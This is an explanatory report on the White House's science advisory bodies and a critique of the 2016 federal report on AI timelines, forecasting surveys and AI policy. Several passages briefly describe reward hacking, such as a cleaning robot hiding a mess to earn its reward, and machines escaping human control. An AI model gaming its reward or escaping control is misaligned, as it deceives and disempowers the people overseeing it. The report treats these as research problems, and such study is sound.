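# How US presidential science advisers assess the future and risks of AI

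## Who advises the US president on science and technology

US presidents take advice on science and technology from three bodies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is part of the White House. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) brings federal agencies together, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) draws most of its members from outside government. The president's science adviser, who normally directs OSTP, helps run all three. The bodies cover subjects ranging from groundwater to nutrition, and since 2016 they have also had to judge how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and what harm it could do.

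### General AI, specialized AI and timelines

Specialized AI, which official texts often call "narrow AI", does one kind of task. For example, a phone app that picks out a child's face from ten thousand photographs may do that job better than the phone's owner, but it cannot explain a lease or plan a holiday. General AI, or AGI, would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, the definition that the White House adopted in 2016. A single AGI assistant could file a family's taxes, teach the children physics and then learn an unfamiliar office job about as fast as a good new employee. Chatbots are hard to classify because one model can handle many kinds of work without matching people at every kind.

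Presidents have reason to ask when general AI might arrive, because a research program, a regulation or a corps of inspectors takes years to build and the government has to start before the need is obvious. Advisers answer with a timeline, which can be a date, a range of dates or a probability that general AI will arrive by a given date. If it is thirty years away, a president can reasonably pay for basic research and concentrate on faulty driving software. With only three years, the president has to settle who tests general AI, who guards it and how people will live when it takes over their work.

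The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) makes a more modest version of this argument, that the government should follow AI worldwide to get early warning of changes that might call for new US policy. The agencies involved promised to watch for milestones, which are achievements that advisers choose in advance as signs that general AI may be getting closer. Investigators can study the dangers of specialized AI by, for example, counting crashes involving driving software, but they can't inspect general AI because it does not exist yet.

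### OSTP, the NSTC and PCAST

For decades presidents took scientific advice from bodies that their successors could abolish. Harry Truman set up a scientific advisory committee in 1951. Dwight Eisenhower brought a science adviser into the White House after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and Richard Nixon later abolished the whole structure. Blevins (2023) traces OSTP to that episode in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a study for Congress's research service. The office had depended on each president's wishes until Congress wrote it into law in 1976. The NSTC and PCAST are still based on executive orders, which are written presidential instructions to federal agencies that a later president can revoke.

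| Body | Origin | Members, and who picks them | Answers to | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Act of Congress, 1976 | A director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and a small staff | The president, with oversight from Congress | White papers, policy frameworks, a memo on research priorities for each budget |
| NSTC | Executive order, 1993 | The vice president, cabinet secretaries and agency heads, plus White House officials whom the president designates | The president, usually through OSTP's director | Strategic plans, guidance for agencies |
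| PCAST | Executive order, 1990 | Mostly scientists, engineers and executives from outside government, whom the president appoints | The president | Public reports and letters |

The term "science adviser" covers two jobs. One is director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a post that Congress created and can oversee. The other is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, who needs no Senate vote and can advise the president in confidence. Past administrations have argued that Congress cannot compel such close aides to testify, but congressional committees and the only court to address the question directly have rejected that view. Most presidents since 1989 have given both jobs to one person. George W. Bush and, in his first term, Donald Trump did not, which left their OSTP directors with a lesser title and perhaps less access to the president. Joe Biden,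 by contrast, gave his adviser a seat in the cabinet.

OSTP is small by Washington standards. Its 2023 budget was $7.97 million, and the president's request for that year covered 46 full-time posts. Yet Blevins found 136 names on a staff list from October 2022. Other agencies lend many of these people, and outside organizations pay the salaries of some fellows. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, objected that money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had reportedly helped pay for staff who could shape policy in fields where he had investments. Congress's audit office reviewed the wider federal scheme for borrowing staff from outside and found it useful for filling gaps in technical skill, but suggested closer oversight.

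The president formally chairs the NSTC, a cabinet-level body, but the president and cabinet members rarely attend, and OSTP staff do the work with agency officials. The 2016 AI subcommittee was typical, with members from seven White House offices and twenty departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration. The council has no budget, so participating agencies fund it. They contributed about $18 million in 2018.

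PCAST's size and leadership change with each president. Biden's council had 27 members at the end of 2022. Trump's January 2025 executive order, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2025), limits the council to 24 members and makes the science adviser and the president's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency its co-chairs. Members receive travel expenses but no pay. Trump named his first members, mostly technology executives, only in March 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026).

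### The law on outside panels

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after a House committee found that outside panels had multiplied without common rules. The act generally applies to a group that the president or an agency establishes or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). It therefore covers PCAST but not the NSTC, whose members are all federal officials.

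The government must announce each PCAST meeting at least 15 days ahead in the Federal Register, its official gazette, with a summary of the agenda and the name of an official the public can contact. A designated federal officer approves the agenda and must attend. The public may watch and send written statements. PCAST must keep detailed minutes, which the chair certifies within 90 days, and any report goes to the Library of Congress for public inspection. Officials can close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Congress's auditors reported in 2020 that some federal committees had broken the rules on minutes.

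An advisory panel's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", but for a presidential panel, the president determines that balance when drafting the order that creates it. Evans and Matthews, who studied PCAST's record from 1990 to 2023 in *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), conclude that a president has wide freedom to build a panel that suits the administration's agenda.

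Conflict-of-interest rules depend on a member's legal status. A "special government employee" works for the government for no more than 130 days a year, must exercise independent judgment, and must disclose financial interests, including shareholdings, for official review. A "representative" speaks for an outside interest, such as an industry or a trade union, and agencies do not review representatives for conflicts.

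The Department of Energy issues the notices of PCAST meetings for financial and administrative reasons. PCAST has no appropriation of its own. In the 2012 budget year, Congress cut OSTP's funding by $2.1 million, about a third, and the administration moved the cost of PCAST to the Energy Department at the same time. That cost is small, at $366,000 in 2022. Trump's 2025 order keeps this arrangement and also gives the energy secretary most of the president's duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. OSTP still runs the panel day to day. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), a notice of a two-hour online meeting that May, lists an officer with an OSTP email address as the contact.

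After a presidential panel issues public recommendations, the president must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The January 2025 order left that duty with the president through an exception for reports to Congress. A later order, the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), extended PCAST to 30 September 2027 and assigned the president's functions under the act to the Secretary of Energy without that exception.

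### How a piece of advice takes shape

The president or a co-chair can request a PCAST study, or the members can raise a subject themselves. A working group then takes on the study. The group can consult companies, universities, state governments and charities, and federal agencies must supply scientific and technical information when the co-chairs ask for it. If the subject is classified, the co-chairs can seek security clearances for members who lack them.

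Members do most of their arguing at this stage, out of public sight. The act does not cover subcommittees that report to a parent panel, or meetings at which members only gather facts and draft papers. Evans and Matthews point out that the government also treats drafts as "predecisional", which exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. They regard this privacy as a strength because members can disagree frankly. It also lets members "socialize" recommendations with the White House before publishing them, though federal officials may not interfere with the panel's findings. Allan Bromley, who chaired PCAST under George H. W. Bush, sent its reports to the cabinet for comment before publication.

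The full council then considers the draft at a formal meeting, and once members approve it, the report or letter goes to the president. Public access to these meetings has varied by administration. PCAST held 11 closed meetings in three years under George H. W. Bush. A group of publishers sued OSTP over the secrecy in 1992, and the White House released all seven reports by Bush's council together that December, a month before he left office. PCAST held only one closed meeting in the next 16 years. Under Barack Obama, all 46 meetings had a closed portion, and he reportedly attended these sessions fairly regularly.

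Officials write NSTC reports, but the process is otherwise similar. For example, the council set up its AI subcommittee in May 2016. OSTP ran five public workshops with universities and other partners, and in June it published a request for information, which drew 161 responses. The subcommittee then wrote a draft, which the NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed and agreed to. The report came out on 12 October with a covering letter from the science adviser, John Holdren, and the government's chief technology officer, Megan Smith.

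### How advice becomes policy

PCAST reports are not binding. The quickest way to make their recommendations binding on agencies is an executive order, because agencies must carry out the president's instructions within the law. An order can also put the advisers in charge of the work. In November 2025 the White House issued an order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order gave the science adviser general leadership of the program and responsibility for coordinating agencies through the NSTC. Presidents can revoke their predecessors' orders, and Trump revoked Biden's PCAST order when he issued his own.

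Budget guidance is slower, and it is OSTP's main means of influence. OSTP first asks agencies what research they think matters most. It then issues a joint memo with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, on the administration's research priorities. Agencies consult the memo as they draw up their spending requests for OMB, and OSTP helps OMB check the requests against the priorities. The president and OMB's director make the administration's final choices, and then Congress decides what to fund. A recommendation that reaches the memo can therefore shape research at a dozen agencies without any public announcement, though it can also be dropped at each later step.

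Advice can also contribute to a research plan, in which the NSTC lays out what federal agencies should study. The NSTC published one for AI alongside the 2016 report. Advisers have less direct control over regulations, because agencies write them. For example, advisers can suggest an approach to self-driving cars, but the Department of Transportation has to turn it into rules. Some advice never leads to a document. After a briefing, a president may ask better questions at the next meeting on the subject, and outsiders can hardly measure this effect.

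### When presidents follow the advice

Pielke and Klein (2009) concluded in *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* that the science adviser had great influence only briefly, after Sputnik, and has since worked mainly as a coordinator of budgets and programs. They drew on public talks by, and interviews with, seven advisers who had served presidents from Lyndon Johnson to George W. Bush. They attribute the decline partly to the spread of expertise through the government, which meant a president no longer needed one wise generalist. About 350 scientists advised the government in 1950, and by 2003 some 8,000 sat on about 400 committees. Ed David, Nixon's adviser, told them that the old kind of adviser, the president's "house intellectual", was unlikely to return soon.

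Evans and Matthews reach a more mixed verdict on PCAST, based on 19 interviews with former members and a search of the archives. They find that the panel gives substantive advice but also lends its prestige to decisions a president has already made. The balance between these roles has shifted with the panel's resources, the administration's agenda, the president's attention and the priorities of the panel's leaders. Whether a president adopts the panel's recommendations is therefore a poor test of its influence, because a White House that picks the members, requests the study and sees the draft may well receive recommendations it already meant to follow. Deborah Stine, who staffed the panel under Obama, made a related point about the 2026 appointments, quoted in R&D World's *A science council without scientists*, that PCASTs "typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints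 them".

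## The 2016 estimate that general AI was decades away

On 12 October 2016, about three months before Barack Obama left office, the National Science and Technology Council published a report that judged general AI to be at least decades away. The council also judged that worries about AI more capable than people should have little effect on current policy. It argued for the two judgments separately, and both arguments have weak points.

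### How the council made the estimate

Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the AI subcommittee that wrote the report. The subcommittee had five months for the work. Between 24 May and 7 July, OSTP held five public workshops, in Seattle (law), Washington (social good), Palo Alto (emerging topics), Pittsburgh (safety and control) and New York (economics). More than 2,000 people attended in person. The request for information closed on 22 July, and OSTP published the responses online in September, five weeks before the report.

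At these meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. Attending and writing in were voluntary, so the answers can't show what share of AI researchers held each view. The NSTC's Committee on Technology nevertheless endorsed the decades-long timeline as its own assessment.

### Three versions of the timeline

In their covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, or before October 2036. In the main text, the National Science and Technology Council reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". It added in a footnote that experts' estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead.

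The three versions don't fit together well. An expert who expected general AI in 2030 thought it was 14 years away, well inside the 20 years that Holdren and Smith had in mind. If such experts existed, what the council called a consensus was at most a majority view, and it cited no source for either the consensus or the range. The letter allows for a small chance of an early arrival, which the main text rules out.

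No one put a number on Holdren and Smith's phrase "very unlikely" either. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, warns that people use words such as "likely" for hugely different degrees of confidence. One official might have read "very unlikely" as one chance in a hundred and another as one in six.

Some of the public responses support a long timeline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep highly capable AI safe, collected extracts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Sven Koenig, who wrote for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, put superhuman, broadly intelligent systems decades away and added that they might never come. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, told OSTP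 that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought general AI unlikely in the near term. The consensus the council reported therefore had some support, though societies that speak for a whole field tend to report its typical views and leave out the outlying ones.

### The gap between specialized and general AI

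The council's main reason was that specialized AI did not seem to lead to general AI, because it saw a "broad chasm" between the two. Each specialized product combined common methods with algorithms for one particular problem, so engineers could not extend a translation program to drive a car. Decades of attempts to broaden such systems had made little progress, and leading researchers told officials that they saw no clear path to general AI.

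The first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but general AI did not follow. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, accepted the council's distinction in Bundy (2017), *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*. He complained only that the council had not explained it to the public, since people who watch a machine play Go brilliantly will naturally assume that it could also drive.

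But the National Science and Technology Council also had evidence that the gap might be narrowing. On a standard image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. The council wrote that the pace had surprised experts. Much of the progress came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, and the same approach was succeeding at many different tasks. Programs that label photographs are still specialized, so their success didn't show that general AI was near. But when the council gave its timeline, it didn't allow for the possibility that experts were underestimating progress, as they had with image recognition.

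### Past optimism

The council's second reason was that forecasts about AI had long been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Early forecasts about machine translation were also too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom the council did not mention, guessed in 1962 that machines would be redesigning themselves by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

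Muehlhauser examined how much this history should lower confidence in later forecasts. Enthusiasm for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and writers often exaggerate it. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

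By then most researchers had become cautious. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, after 2022. The failed forecasts therefore came largely from one generation of pioneers. They are a reason to doubt an enthusiast's forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts by researchers who grew up hearing about those failures and might have overcorrected.

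### The record of long-range forecasts

Elsewhere in the report, the council warned that AI would be hard to forecast and cited two studies in a footnote. One was a 2012 review for the Defense Department by Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy. According to the council, the review found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips".

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recounts how Mullins's team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against what happened. Overall, the forecasts were generally better than uninformed guesses, but accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Random guessing is an odd standard for dates, however, because it is hard to say how often a guess would come close if, for example, someone predicts in 1970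 that a technology will arrive in 1990. Open Philanthropy found the "random guess" baselines in the team's later work unconvincing for this sort of reason. It commissioned a follow-up from Mullins that aimed to check at least 400 forecasts of ten years or more, and found those results hard to learn from too.

Even if the coin-flip finding is right, it does not support a late date for general AI, because "very unlikely in the next 20 years" is itself a 20-year forecast and deserves the same distrust. The team's journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. A poor forecasting record is a reason to spread the probability of general AI over more years, including early ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than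 others, though the team could not explain why.

The other study was Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. It drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. The council summarized it as showing that most forecasters expected general AI "in the next 20 years". The researchers made a narrower claim, that over a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Shorter forecasts also fall within 20 years, so the council's "most" could be right as a count, but Armstrong and his colleagues do not state it.

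Their other findings weaken the council's argument more. Experts' predicted dates varied about as much as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the task, since experts judge well when they often face similar problems and soon learn whether they were right, and forecasters of general AI do neither. The researchers also distinguish work that needs only effort, which managers can schedule, from work that needs a new idea. If general AI needs new ideas, its arrival is about as hard to date as the proof of a famous open problem in mathematics. On this evidence, expert consensus is weak support for a forecast of "at least decades", as it would be for "next year".

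In Fye and colleagues' data, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. The council relied on expert opinion to estimate when general AI would arrive, so a quantitative method might have worked better.

### What the council's own survey implied

The council cited one survey about general AI, sixteen pages after the timeline. According to the council's summary, 80% of the AI researchers who replied believed that general AI would eventually arrive, and half thought there was at least a 50% chance of it arriving by 2040.

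Those figures imply an average probability of at least 25% by 2040. Suppose the optimistic half all said exactly 50%, the lowest figure that fits the summary, and everyone else said zero. The average would then be 25%, and any other answers consistent with the summary would make it higher. Holdren and Smith's window closed four years earlier, in 2036. If "very unlikely" meant 10% or less, then for the two estimates to agree, at least 15 percentage points of the average respondent's probability had to fall between 2036 and 2040. The report does not explain why so much of the probability would fall in those years.

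For the original survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. The table shows the median year for each group, and the average probability they gave that such AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

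| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Conferences on general AI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
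| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

Half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance by 2022, so the same reasoning puts the average for 2036 at 5% or more. For the average to be as low as 5%, respondents' probabilities would have to barely change for 14 years and then rise sharply. A straight line between the medians for all respondents, from 10% in 2022 to 50% in 2040, passes through about 41% in 2036. The same calculation for the most-cited authors gives about 28%. These estimates are crude, but neither is close to what most people would call "very unlikely".

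The council's summary also differs from the survey in several ways, and they do not all favour the same conclusion:

- **Who answered.** The council called the respondents AI researchers. In fact 20 of them named philosophy as their main discipline, and more than two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. The largest group had gone to conferences on general AI, and its members were committed to the idea. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050.
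- **What they were asked about.** The survey's machine could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. That is an easier test than the full range of cognitive tasks in the White House definition, although some professions also require hands.
- **Whether general AI would ever come.** The survey did not ask this directly. The 80% may be a rounded version of the 83.5% who named a year by which the chance would reach 90%. Only 4% said that the chance would never reach 50%.
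- **What could go wrong.** Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31% on average, including 18% for an "existential catastrophe". The council left this out.

Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers when they calculated their averages. Counting those people lowers the share who gave even odds by 2040 from 50% to about 48%, and the minimum average probability from 25% to 24%. People who thought the subject foolish may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered, too few to show whether skeptics had stayed away.

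Other polls gave later dates. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organizers asked 123 participants when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said more than 50 years, and another fifty said never. If the council had cited that poll, its timeline would have looked cautious. Instead, it cited Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the predictions "highly uncertain". Uncertainty is a poor reason to move from a chance of roughly one in four, or more, to "very unlikely". The council could fairly have called general AI before 2036 less likely than not.

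### Milestones and monitoring

Since forecasts were unreliable, the council wanted the government to watch for milestones. Researchers at the workshops disagreed about which ones, because they had different ideas of how general AI would come about.

Some expected specialized systems to broaden gradually until one could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks. Their example of a milestone was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others expected separate methods to merge, so they would look for a single method that could do the work of several. Still others thought that progress depended on solving particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to another. With transfer learning, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French,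 or to write poetry in Russian.

Only the housecleaning robot comes close to a test that an official could apply. It is a doubtful sign of general intelligence, though, because it also depends on good mechanical hands, and robotics need not advance at the same pace as thinking. Levermore (2023) scored a separate expert survey from 2016 and found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts predicted, and robotics more slowly. The milestones for merged methods and transfer learning had no threshold, so any new program might count as a small step toward either.

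The National Science and Technology Council made three recommendations for monitoring progress in AI. In Recommendation 10, it told the AI subcommittee to monitor developments, report regularly to senior officials, consider reporting to the public, and revise the list of milestones as knowledge advanced and expert opinion changed. In Recommendation 11, it called for the government to follow AI in other countries. In Recommendation 12, it urged companies to tell the government about their general progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon. The council also suggested ways to track progress, which included repeating expert surveys often enough to see opinion change, running prediction markets that pay people for accurate forecasts, and tracking publications and patents.

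This was a sensible response to uncertainty and would have cost little, but it relied heavily on laboratories being open about their work. Commercial laboratories regularly published their findings in 2016, although the council noted that competition might make them more secretive. Recommendation 12 had no legal force, so a company could withhold the advance that officials most needed to know about. The three recommendations also included no reporting dates and no plan for what the government should do when a milestone was reached.

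### Whether the fears should change policy

The council then discussed superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. Some writers predict that an AI able to design better AI would start an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation quickly builds a more capable one. The council thought this was far from certain and that machines might instead keep improving gradually after passing human level. It accepted that if machines escaped human control, people could lose power over their own future or even die out.

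But the council argued that officials did not need to settle how likely this was, because the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Bundy approved of this argument and of the decision to set the more dramatic predictions aside.

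The council was in effect saying that early preparation would add almost no cost, because officials would take nearly all the same steps anyway. If so, the dispute over timelines hardly matters. If early preparation does add a real cost, it is worthwhile only when the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the government will need it, is greater than that cost. At a probability of 25%, the harm has to be more than four times the cost, and at 5%, more than twenty times.

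The council was right about some research, such as work on reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its instructions. For example, a cleaning robot might cover up a mess to earn its reward for a tidy room. Alex Kozak of X, a technology laboratory that had been part of Google, told OSTP that work on this and related problems would make products safer. Nick Bostrom, who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence, listed reward hacking among four topics that were ready for research and would help with long-term risks. Public money for that research is well spent under either view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering, even though its members had doubts about superintelligence.

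The argument fails when a measure matters mainly for very capable AI and takes years to prepare. Andrew Critch of MIRI gave an example in his response to OSTP. Machine learning researchers often build a system and see what happens, which is efficient when a failure does little harm. Critch argued that nobody should complete a superintelligent machine this way, so scientists should start work on a theory that would let them predict its behaviour before switching it on. He also wanted them to learn the habits of computer security experts, who try to break their own systems. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, an AI laboratory, asked for public funding so that researchers could start early instead of reacting to serious problems.

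According to the report, researchers told officials that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If general AI arrived in 2040 and safety methods for it also took 15 years, a government would have to start work by 2025 to have them ready. If it waited for a milestone that appeared in 2035, it would not finish until 2050. Watching for milestones is enough only if they appear early enough to leave time for preparation, and the council did not estimate how much warning they would give or how long preparation would take.

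The council did hedge against this by including long-term research among its policies. But a government certain that the fears were baseless would have less reason to pay for research on them, which weakens the claim that the policies are "almost exactly the same" either way. The claim also doesn't help a budget official decide how much to spend or how soon, the questions that remained in dispute.

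### Reactions from people who expected more of AI

MIRI called the result "very promising", even though the group existed largely because of the dangers that the council did not want driving policy. It welcomed the council's acknowledgement of the debate about AI risk and support for long-term research, and it noted that the council had cited the review by Armstrong and colleagues, which MIRI counted as one of its own papers. Official recognition of its subject may have mattered more to this small research group than the council's estimate of when general AI would arrive.

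Bill Hibbard, who wrote a 2002 book on superintelligent machines, was harsher. The council had mentioned that people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) answered that the better comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that OSTP knew this and did not want to alarm the public, but offered no evidence.

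Hibbard argued that because human minds depend on physical brains, technology will inevitably produce brains as good and then better. He expected machines to eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, and those who can afford the largest artificial brains to gain a growing advantage over everyone else. He gave no date for general AI, so his argument does not contradict the 20-year estimate.

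The two views lead to different policies. The council recommended transparency about how AI makes decisions when state and local governments use it with federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, including private companies' systems. He accepted that this could help criminals build dangerous AI, and proposed that governments detect and analyse powerful systems around the world, as they already do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An inspection system on that scale would take years to set up, and a government worried only about faulty driving software would have little reason to start.

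## Specialized AI in the 2016 report, and what the government did with the advice

On 12 October 2016, the day the National Science and Technology Council published its report, *WIRED* released an interview with Barack Obama about AI. MIT News reported that Obama was guest-editing the November issue and had chosen to talk with Joi Ito, director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, they had met at the White House in August, while officials were still working on the report. They talked for more than an hour about subjects including self-driving cars, national security and the economy.

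The interview, like the report, distinguished specialized AI from general AI. *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships* (Madanapalle, 2016) gave self-driving cars, chatbots, digital assistants and search engines as examples of specialized AI. It also said that general AI might come soon, although the president's advisers had just put it at least decades away. Only three of their 23 recommendations were about monitoring progress in AI, and most of the others concerned systems that people were already using or testing.

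### Regulating the product

The National Science and Technology Council wanted agencies to start from the rules that already governed each product, and it did not propose a general law on AI. Most people who answered OSTP's request for information thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise at that stage. Under the council's approach, an agency could leave its rules alone if they dealt with the new risk, and should adapt them if they did not. It should count the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds, and look for ways to lower the cost of compliance without making the product less safe or the market less fair.

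For example, a driverless car might misread a scene that any person would understand, but it can't get drunk or fall asleep. A regulator who considered only the software's mistakes could block a car that would have saved lives. An agency needs people who understand the software to compare its risks with those of human drivers, so the council told agencies to put technical experts in senior positions and to borrow staff from universities and elsewhere.

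This approach suits products that already have a regulator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for cars and can recall dangerous ones, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft. No comparable agency approves the software that scores criminal defendants or sorts job applications, so the council had less to recommend for those uses.

### Driverless cars and drones

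American drivers were involved in about one death for every 100 million miles traveled, and the council called matching that rate "a formidable challenge" for automated vehicles. Most driving is routine, but a good driver also knows when to cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash or get past a double-parked van. Such situations are individually rare, but there are many kinds, and an automated car has to handle nearly all of them to match a person's record. Software that learns from examples is most reliable in situations similar to those examples, so developers need data on rare events.

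Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether a car is safe. A fleet of driverless cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause one death per 100 million miles on average, but it would have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without any. Its chance of causing no deaths falls to 5% only after about 300 million miles. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need six years to drive that far, and their software would probably change several times in that time.

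Near misses and minor crashes are more common than fatal ones, so they could provide evidence sooner. Commercial airlines share reports of such incidents, but the council found no comparable system for cars. Only fatal accidents were reported consistently, and states and localities collected other safety data in different ways, if at all. The council recommended that the Department of Transportation work with companies and researchers to share more data. This recommendation depended on companies' willingness to help, as did the council's request that AI laboratories disclose their progress.

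An FAA rule that took effect on 29 August 2016 allowed widespread commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds for the first time. A licensed operator had to keep the drone in sight, fly it only by day and no higher than 400 feet, and avoid flying over people. The FAA planned to relax these limits as data showed how to do so safely. It had not announced a clear path to allowing flights without a human pilot in control, which would rely most on AI.

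### Unfair decisions about people

Speakers at OSTP's workshops often cited an investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, into software that some judges used to estimate whether defendants would commit more crimes. ProPublica presented evidence that the software's scores were racially biased. The council warned that software trained on old records could reproduce prejudice in them. For example, if a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, the program may favor people who resemble those the company has already hired.

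Software can also be unfair when neither its designers nor its data are biased. The council borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a program to detect false names. People who invent names often choose fanciful ones, so the program learns to flag any first name that appears only once in the data. This works for most users. But in a small ethnic group with its own naming traditions, more first names will appear only once because fewer people share them, so the program will wrongly reject a higher proportion of the group's members.

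An overall accuracy score can hide such errors. One photo-captioning program labeled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, even though it had been right about a high percentage of all photos in its developers' tests. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told officials that developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and create a specialized test for each. These tests would catch the errors that someone had foreseen. Testers can also submit fictional cases that differ in only one respect, such as a job applicant's age, and compare the results.

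The council told federal agencies to take extra care that software used in important decisions about individuals was effective and fair, and to test it. It said agencies that paid for such software through grants to state and local governments should review the grants' terms. The recommendation would not cover private employers or a city that bought a policing program with its own money.

### From the laboratory to the open world

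Researchers told officials that concern about safety was one of the main things holding back the use of AI. Engineers control what a machine encounters in a laboratory, but outside it the machine will meet things that nobody planned for. Several speakers cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, which uses a cleaning robot to show what can go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it cross a room faster, or throw out a phone along with the candy wrappers. It might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop. Some habits it learned while cleaning a factory floor could be dangerous in an office.

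The robot could be better than any person at finding dirt and still do all of these things. Its designers can't write a rule for every object in every house, so they have to give it something like common sense. The council reported that progress on this was slow.

In principle, the council set a strict standard for release, under which developers should not deploy a system unless they could be justifiably confident that it was safe and controllable. It wanted them to learn from aircraft, bridge and power plant engineers, who collect evidence that a design is safe and present it as a formal argument. It admitted that machine learning was still partly an art that relied on intuition and experiment. It left professional societies to develop AI safety engineering and did not propose outside checks of a company's evidence, except where a regulator already carried them out.

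### Cyber attack and defense

Protecting a computer system takes a lot of expert time, and the council hoped AI could do some of this work at much lower cost. It pointed to a contest held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. In the final on 4 August 2016, automated systems competed to find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA then published all the code the systems produced so others could learn from it.

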